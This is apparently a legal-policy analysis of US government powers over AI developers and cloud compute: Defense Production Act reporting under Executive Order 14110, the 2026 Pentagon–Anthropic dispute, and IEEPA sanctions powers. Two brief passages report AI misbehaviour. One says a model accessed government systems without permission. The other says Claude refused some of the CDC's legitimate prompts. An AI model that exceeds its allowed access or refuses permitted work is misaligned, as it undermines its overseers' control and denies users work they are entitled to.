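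Before compelling a report, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to $10,000 and a year in prison, the same maximum as for breaking the rules on rated orders. If a company asks for its answers to be kept confidential, the government may not disclose them unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who wilfully leaks confidential answers faces the same penalties as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

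The power in section 705 lasts while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". If Congress let the Act lapse in December 2026, officials could argue that they may keep asking questions until late 2028. A company might reply that section 705 itself expires with the Act.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses the power for one-off surveys of particular industries, and the department backed its 2021 request for chip data with the threat of compulsion. The bureau surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to Bullock (2024), *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Such surveys are routine. When the bureau sought to renew its paperwork clearance for them in August 2025, it estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend an average of 11 hours each, according to the Federal Register's *National Security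 and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. In November 2026, Newsroom America listed a new survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

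The first group was companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws to attack. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The companies had to report:

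- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The second group was anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. If OpenAI trained a model on Microsoft's machines, OpenAI would report the training and Microsoft would report the cluster.

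The order set thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department could write its own. The thresholds are measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication.

| Subject of the report | Threshold | Time a cluster at the threshold would need, at full theoretical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | About 17 minutes |
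| Any other model | More than 10^26 operations | About 11.6 days |
| Cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | Not applicable |

Training an ordinary model with 10^26 operations would take 11.6 days at 10^20 operations per second. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the training would take 29 days.

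An Nvidia H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster at the threshold would have roughly 100,000 H100s. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify a number format, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could have been above or below the threshold depending on which format officials used.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department judged that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold would cover far more models today. The computing capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 16 hours, if all of it could work on one model at full theoretical speed. The department would have needed to update the thresholds, as the order required it to do regularly.

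### From a survey to a quarterly rule

The bureau sent out its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), so officials would have struggled to compare the results. By September the bureau had received answers from major developers and compute providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

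The bureau then proposed to make the reports permanent. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes the survey as a pilot. Under the proposed rule, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to conduct a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above the threshold. The company would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

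The rule would have given officials good information about long-planned projects, but not reliable warning of every run. A developer planning to start a large run on 1 August would have told the bureau by 15 April, and officials could have had detailed answers by early June. But if the developer had decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June, its next notice would not have been due until 15 July, after a 29-day run would have finished.

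The proposal also dropped the requirement that a cluster sit in a single data centre, which could have extended reporting to machines spread over several buildings. It raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It applied the model threshold to each training run, whereas the order had counted all the computing used to train a model. A developer might therefore have argued that its initial training and later fine-tuning were separate runs, each below the threshold. An American company could not have avoided reporting by moving the work abroad, because the rule covered foreign branches.

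The bureau thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. That is 30 times the average for an ordinary industrial survey, but little work for companies of this size.

Companies might also have given false or incomplete answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) criticised the order for lacking robust spot-checks and proposed that cloud companies verify what their customers report. A cloud company can probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to tell training from inference and to measure how much computing a customer has used, but these records cannot show what data went into a model or which safety tests the developer ran. The government could have made a rougher check by comparing developers' reports with those from cluster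 owners. Section 705 would also have let it inspect premises, but the proposed rule did not set up any inspections.

### What remains after the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department never finalised the quarterly reporting rule, and the AGORA database of AI policies still lists it as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The department does not appear to have formally withdrawn the rule, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding.

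The department could still send AI developers another survey without a new order from the President, because a separate 2012 executive order gives it the power to conduct surveys.

No federal rule now appears to require companies to report large training runs or clusters. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary testing. Companies may, however, have to report security incidents. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reports that the administration introduced such a requirement on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had accessed government systems without permission. The penalties were unclear. Even if this account is right, officials would not learn from incident reports that a company was about to start a large training run.

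Other proposals would go further. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that in October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. California, New York and Illinois already have laws that cover transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

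### Whether the reports were lawful

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that Biden had no authority to require these reports. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, which is meant to secure goods and services for national defense. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply and that the reports would mainly have helped officials design future AI regulation. The brief relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it.

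Some of this criticism is misplaced. Mehra objects to the order's concerns about fraud, bias and lost jobs, but section 4.2 did not require companies to report on any of these. The bureau also gave reasons that fit the Act much better. Makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI in their products, so the government wanted to know which models would be available, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them. Buchanan's explanation would have been harder to defend in court, because checking that products are safe before the public gets them sounds like ordinary product regulation. A company challenging the reports would surely have quoted him.

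The DPA's statement of policy covers defense needs "during peacetime", so the text does not support the objection by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, that the DPA is an emergency law. President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that using section 705 for peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans in business. Congress settled that point in 2003 by expressly authorising industry studies. The January 2024 survey therefore had a strong legal basis.

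The quarterly rule is a harder case because it had no end date, whereas earlier surveys each produced a single assessment of an industry. Bullock replies that the Act does not prohibit continuous surveys. Its power to require "reports and the keeping of such records" supports him, since it suggests duties that can last. But officials must define the scope of an inquiry before it begins, and the proposed rule left that scope open, with questions that "may not be limited to" the listed topics. A developer could have accepted the rule as a whole and still refused to answer a question outside those topics.

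No court decided the matter. The developers had the best standing to sue but showed little interest in doing so. Anthropic asked to report every six months instead of every three, and OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

Mehra also suggests that the costs of reporting might trigger the major questions doctrine. This seems unlikely if the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was anywhere near correct. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost the whole industry $2.5 million a year. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that requiring government approval for AI models would certainly raise a major question, but they note that compulsory reports on large training runs would not necessarily restrict a model's release. A court would probably see requiring reports as a much smaller claim of power than requiring approval.

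Mehra accepts that a President could lawfully use the Act to make AI companies disclose security weaknesses, if the aim were to guard against specific foreign threats. Section 4.2 required developers to report how they protected their training runs and model weights. A future order could therefore require many of the same disclosures, as long as the President tied each one to a defence need.

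## Whether a developer can be made to supply its model on government terms

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the government punished it under other laws. The Trump administration appears never to have issued a DPA order. None is among the government actions that Anthropic challenged in court, so no judge has decided whether the order Hegseth threatened would have been lawful.

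### The February 2026 ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model the department had already deployed.

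In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

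On 9 January 2026 Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic had three days to respond, whereas the DPAS gives a supplier at least 10 working days to answer a rated order, except in an emergency.

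Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. He added that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, but in his post he cited no law that would require it to.

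The formal designation was dated 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment behind it, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing a new contract.

### The supply chain cases

The government based the designation on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| Statute | Court | Ruling | Latest known position |
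|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252, on suppliers to national security computer systems | Federal district court in Northern California | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Ruling in effect on 25 September |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713, on supply chain security in federal purchasing | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 | Request for rehearing undecided on 20 November |

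In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company was not covered by section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. In her view, Congress had covert acts in mind, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth order contractors to drop all business with the company. Lin's ruling did not require the department to keep using Claude.

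The appeals court's majority decided that a supplier could "otherwise manipulate" a product under section 4713 without any bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, criticises this reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority also accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception by "nefarious actors", not at a contractor honestly enforcing its terms.

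Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The court had not answered the request when Morse wrote on 20 November.

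### Priority access to the existing service

Rozenshtein explains that the legality of a DPA order to an AI developer depends on what the government demands. The easiest demand to defend is priority access to the service that other customers already get. Section 101 of the Act clearly authorises this, and agencies use that section to buy software and IT services.

Priority access would not have settled the February dispute, because the department already had Claude. It wanted different terms, and a priority rating alone does not change a contract's terms.

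### The same model without usage limits

The government would argue that Claude without usage limits is the same product, because the model's weights and abilities would be the same and only the contract would change. Section 101 lets the President require "acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of performing it, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. The DPAS normally lets a supplier insist on its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that rule. Hegseth could have had his own department place a rated order, but he would have needed Commerce's help to override the rule or to allocate Anthropic's services.

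Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service. It does not offer Claude to anyone without them, so the government would be demanding a product the company does not supply. Whether the Act allows this is disputed. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. The Act's reference to capable suppliers gives this view some support, since a company can be capable of making something it has never sold.

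James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reads the Act more narrowly. If Congress had wanted to force companies to supply unfamiliar products, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine, which featured in the Supreme Court's recent ruling on emergency tariffs, would help Anthropic for the same reason. The government could reply that Congress clearly meant the Act to let Presidents direct private companies.

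Baker's reading helps Anthropic only if a court agrees that the usage limits are part of the product. Each supply chain case produced a finding that could help the side that lost. Lin found that the limits were "purely contractual", with no technical means of enforcement, which supports the government's claim that Claude would be the same product without them. The appeals court accepted that a supplier might manipulate how a product works by enforcing contractual restrictions. Anthropic could cite that finding against the government, because restrictions that affect how a product works look like part of it. Neither finding would settle the question, because neither court was interpreting the DPA.

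Anthropic's negotiating record is also mixed evidence on whether the two disputed limits were regular terms of sale. Both had been in every version of its terms for the department, which suggests they were. But the company had relaxed many other limits, so the government could argue that Anthropic's terms were always open to change.

The legal scholar Charlie Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Though the words "upon such conditions" are broad, a court could read them as letting the government divide a scarce supply but not rewrite a seller's licence. The government has used the allocation power so rarely that there is little precedent either way.

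Anthropic would also point to Hegseth's remark that the department had many other vendors who did not raise these concerns. The remark would make compulsion look unnecessary, but it probably would not defeat the order, because section 101 leaves it to the President to judge what is necessary.

Even if the government won, removing the contractual limits might not get it everything it wanted, because a model can refuse requests that the contract permits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. But a company under compulsion might do only what the order strictly required.

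### A retrained model

The government could therefore go further and order Anthropic to train the restrictions out of Claude. Such an order would look much more like a demand for a new product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace it. Baker's objection would be much stronger against this order than in a dispute over contract terms.

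The government's best answer is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a "critical technology item", which could describe retraining. But even if the Act covers retraining, the government would still have to show that it can force a company to do work the company does not offer customers.

The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, over a phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's security features. Apple objected to building a weaker version of its product. The FBI dropped the demand after it got into the phone another way, so no appeals court ruled on it. In a New York case, a magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help, saying the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to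 confer".

The government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than it had in the iPhone cases, because the Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly lets the President compel companies to perform contracts. In the iPhone cases, the government relied on the All Writs Act, an old and very general law that lets courts issue orders to support their existing powers. A judge might still hesitate to read the DPA as a power to make engineers build something their company considers dangerous.

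### Training choices as speech

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people express views they reject. Developers decide during training how a model should respond to moral and political questions. If those decisions are editorial, like a newspaper's choice of what to print, an order to reverse them might be unconstitutional even if the DPA authorised it.

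The law is unsettled on whether ordering a developer to retrain its model would violate its right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform can be exercising free speech when it uses algorithms to select and arrange posts, but several justices doubted how far this principle extends. A model's answers are further from human editing than a list of posts, because no employee chooses each answer. The government could also argue that it wants the retrained model for its own use, so nobody would mistake the answers for Anthropic's opinions. Anthropic would have a weaker free-speech claim against an order that only removed contractual limits, because the model's answers would stay the same.

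The 2026 rulings leave this question open. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the government but expressly did not decide its broader claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. The appeals court rejected the company's free-speech claim, but that case was about excluding a supplier, not forcing it to retrain a model.

### The threat as leverage

The government can benefit from the DPA without issuing an order. A developer that wilfully disobeys an order risks criminal penalties, and the law is too uncertain for its lawyers to promise a win. Bullock expected a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can do within days. The company might prefer to negotiate before an order is issued. Baker writes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Commerce Secretary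 Raimondo's 2021 request to chipmakers worked this way.

Anthropic had much more to lose by giving in than the chipmakers did. It told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created the company. It resisted even though other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

The threat to use the DPA also weakened the government's later case. Lin pointed out that using it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company a likely saboteur days later.

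The supply chain designation put far more financial pressure on Anthropic than the DPA's maximum fine of $10,000 could have. Anthropic estimated that the designation and related bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

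If the government excludes a developer, it loses the product. If the department decided it could not do without a particular model, it would still need the developer's agreement or a law that compels supply. Congress may also limit the use of exclusion. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a July forum post, describes a defence bill that would prohibit designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If that became law, a future defence secretary in the same dispute would have more reason to try the DPA.

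## Economic emergency powers over cloud and AI transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for most American economic sanctions, works mainly by stopping transactions that involve foreigners, whereas the DPA works mainly by making companies supply things. A President could use IEEPA to cut off a foreign company that rents American chips, but would find it very hard to use against an American company training its own model in the United States.

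### The terms of the Act

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* lets the President use its powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and the President must declare a national emergency over it. Using the powers against a new threat requires a new declaration.

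The President can then investigate, regulate, compel, cancel or prohibit transactions, and can block them during an investigation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs in the main provision and eleven things they apply to, such as the "use", "transfer" or "importation" of property, which makes 99 possible actions. Each action must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

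When the government blocks property, the owner keeps legal title but cannot use, move or sell it. The government can take ownership only when the US is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or its nationals, and only from foreigners who the President determines had a part in the hostilities or attack.

The President can also demand sworn reports on a transaction before, during or after it takes place. He must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", report to it immediately after using the powers, and update it every six months. A company that obeys an order in good faith is not liable to the customer it cuts off, much as section 707 of the DPA protects a supplier that fills a rated order.

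IEEPA's penalties are far heavier than the DPA's. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty, which does not require wilfulness, can reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large cloud contract, that could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Foreign customers and American developers

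A foreign company that rents chips in Texas has an interest in the rental contract, in any money it has paid in advance, and in the data and model weights it stores there. The American cloud company that owns the chips has to obey US government orders. If the President has declared an emergency that covers the foreign customer's activity, he can forbid the cloud company to serve that customer.

If the customer is an American developer using its own data, the President might still identify a real foreign threat, such as spies who want to steal the model's weights. That would satisfy the Act's requirement of a foreign threat, but the training run would involve no obvious foreign property.

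Government lawyers could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, and courts have sometimes read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an American charity, because "interest" included a beneficial interest held by foreigners. But the charity was holding money to spend on people abroad, whereas a minority shareholder in an AI company has no claim to any particular server or set of weights. Sanctions practice also helps the developer, because the Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked based on its ownership only if blocked persons own at least half of it.

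*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) says the President would need a "stretched" interpretation of IEEPA to make American developers submit their models for government review, and that courts would probably reject it. The paper spends only a couple of sentences on this point, but IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest in property supports its conclusion.

The President would have a better case for restricting the developer's foreign business. He could forbid the developer to accept money from a particular foreign investor, or to sell its services to companies in a particular country. Losing that money might slow the next training run, but the order would not prohibit the run.

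### Information, TikTok and WeChat

IEEPA does not let the President restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. A separate exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Some exports of information are not protected, including those that would break the espionage laws.

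These exceptions mattered in August 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then told American companies to stop carrying the apps in their app stores and, in TikTok's case from November, to stop hosting its data. Federal judges halted the bans in three cases:

- On 19 September a magistrate judge in San Francisco suspended the WeChat ban. She found that its users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment, since many Chinese speakers in the US had no real substitute for the app.
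- On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, suspended the ban on new TikTok downloads. He suspended the other restrictions on 7 December.
- On 30 October a judge in Pennsylvania suspended the TikTok restrictions in a case brought by people who made videos for the app.

The government argued in the TikTok cases that it was regulating business deals, not the videos. Nichols thought this argument would probably fail because the purpose and effect of blocking the deals were to stop Americans from sharing information on the app. The Pennsylvania judge also relied on the exception for informational materials. All three rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021 before an appeals court settled the issue. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force TikTok's sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

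Model weights are digital information, so the TikTok rulings would help anyone who wanted to download a Chinese model published for free. A foreign company renting American chips could similarly argue that if the President blocked the rental, he would indirectly prevent it from exporting the weights it was training.

The government has a good answer while training is under way, because the Treasury's sanctions regulations have long excluded information that is not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction from the exemption for informational materials, and the final weights do not exist until training ends. After that, the foreign company's argument is much stronger, unless the weights are already covered by export controls, which rest on a different statute. No court appears to have decided whether weights count as informational materials.

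### Identifying foreign cloud customers

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing capacity) identify their foreign customers and keep records, as banks do. It targeted hackers who rent American servers under false names, since the government cannot block a foreign customer it does not know about. The order relied on a cyber emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015, according to *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021).

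The Commerce Department (2024) did not publish a proposed rule until three years later. By then Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added a duty to report on AI training. These reports had a different legal basis from the ones Biden demanded from domestic developers, which rested on the DPA. Under the Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had three main duties:

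- They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department how they did it.
- They would have had to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.
- They would have had to cut off or restrict a foreign customer if the department ordered it.

The wording of the reporting duty would have made it hard for a foreign company to avoid a report by renting chips through an American subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the duty might cover every sufficiently large model, because the department had not yet set the technical limits. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a cloud company would "know" about a training run if it was aware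 of a high probability of one, and that officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness, so a company could not have avoided reporting by asking no questions.

The department would have needed more evidence to cut off a customer than to demand a report. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the department would have needed "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the foreign person or jurisdiction was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Training a large model is not in itself malicious cyber activity, so officials would have received reports of many foreign training runs that the rule gave them no power to stop.

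The rule is still a proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 also ended the instruction to collect training reports. His 2021 order appears to remain in force, and a presidential message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13* describes the cyber emergency behind it as continuing. The department could therefore still finish the customer identification part of the rule. A new order from the President would be the safest way to restore the training reports part.

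The government has meanwhile relied more on export controls. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries.

### Foreign technology in American data centres

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, covers foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers. It declared a separate emergency over information technology from "foreign adversaries", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department can prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it if the technology comes from a company that an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and the department finds an undue or unacceptable risk.

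The Commerce Department's supply chain rules, in force since 2021, cover cloud services and products that are integral to AI. The department has used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in cars. It could try to use them against a Chinese AI service sold to American businesses, although the seller would surely cite the TikTok rulings.

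Progress slowed in 2026. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) describes how the administration pushed out two key officials from the office that runs these rules. The administration also shelved restrictions on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centres before a planned summit with President Xi, according to The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. The President has broad power to prohibit transactions, but an analyst quoted in The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* thought China's threat to restrict rare-earth exports "ties the president's hands".

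A different agency later took up a narrower version of the idea. In August, China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data over fibre-optic cables within data centres. Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year but could still change or drop it.

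The Justice Department's Data Security Program, another IEEPA programme, already affects data centres. Since April 2025 it has limited the access that countries such as China have to large collections of sensitive data about Americans. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data centre developers to check whether their suppliers, staff or investors could give those countries access to the data. The programme would usually not apply to a foreign customer that brings its own data and only wants computing time, because it regulates access to Americans' data.

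### The tariff ruling and the power to "regulate"

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that tariffs are taxes, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Act's other verbs do not involve raising revenue either. The Act also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

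The justices split evenly into three groups over the major questions doctrine and its demand for clear authorisation from Congress.

| Justices | Did IEEPA authorise the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, even to emergency statutes, and the President lacked clear authorisation |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court did not need it, because an ordinary reading gave the same answer |
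| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs statutes, and Congress had given clear authorisation anyway |

No majority therefore decided whether the doctrine applies to IEEPA. The Supreme Court also declined to set the outer limits of the power to "regulate" imports. Its reasoning still gives some guidance on computing.

If a President charged foreign customers a fee for each hour they used an American chip, he would probably lose in court because the fee would look like a tax. A ban on a particular foreign customer would be much easier to defend. The majority described the Act's verbs as ways to sanction foreign actors or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and Presidents have used them that way for decades.

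It is less clear whether the Act allows a limit on the total number of chips that foreigners could rent. Kagan gave import quotas as an example of what the Act allows. Kavanaugh warned in his dissent that Roberts's use of the major questions doctrine might rule quotas out, because they can affect the economy as much as tariffs do. But only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion.

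The widest reading of IEEPA would let the President require licenses for all frontier training in the United States, on the theory that every large developer has some foreign investor or customer. No President has used IEEPA this way, and Roberts treated a similar lack of precedent as evidence against the tariffs. Kagan would also ask whether Congress would plausibly have granted such a power in these words. Even the dissenters might hesitate. Kavanaugh treated the tariffs as a matter of foreign affairs partly because they did not apply to goods made in America. That argument would be hard to make about a model trained in Texas by an American company.

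The case also shows that an unlawful order can stay in effect for months after a court rules against it. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026), almost nine months after the trade court's ruling. If courts paused a ruling against an order on computing for that long, the developer would in practice have lost the case, even if it won the final judgment.

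### A foreign-owned firm on rented chips

Suppose a Singapore company with Chinese owners rents 100,000 H100s in Texas from an American cloud company for 30 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 72 million GPU-hours cost $144 million. If the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, the company can train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in Biden's revoked order.

The President would first need a declared emergency that covers the company's conduct. The 2015 cyber emergency would apply if officials found that the company was using the cluster for hacking, but not if it was training an ordinary chatbot. The 2019 supply chain emergency is a poor fit because the company is buying American technology, not supplying its own. For an ordinary commercial model, the President would probably need to declare a new emergency. He would have to find that foreign rivals' use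 of American chips to build frontier models was an unusual and extraordinary threat that came substantially from abroad.

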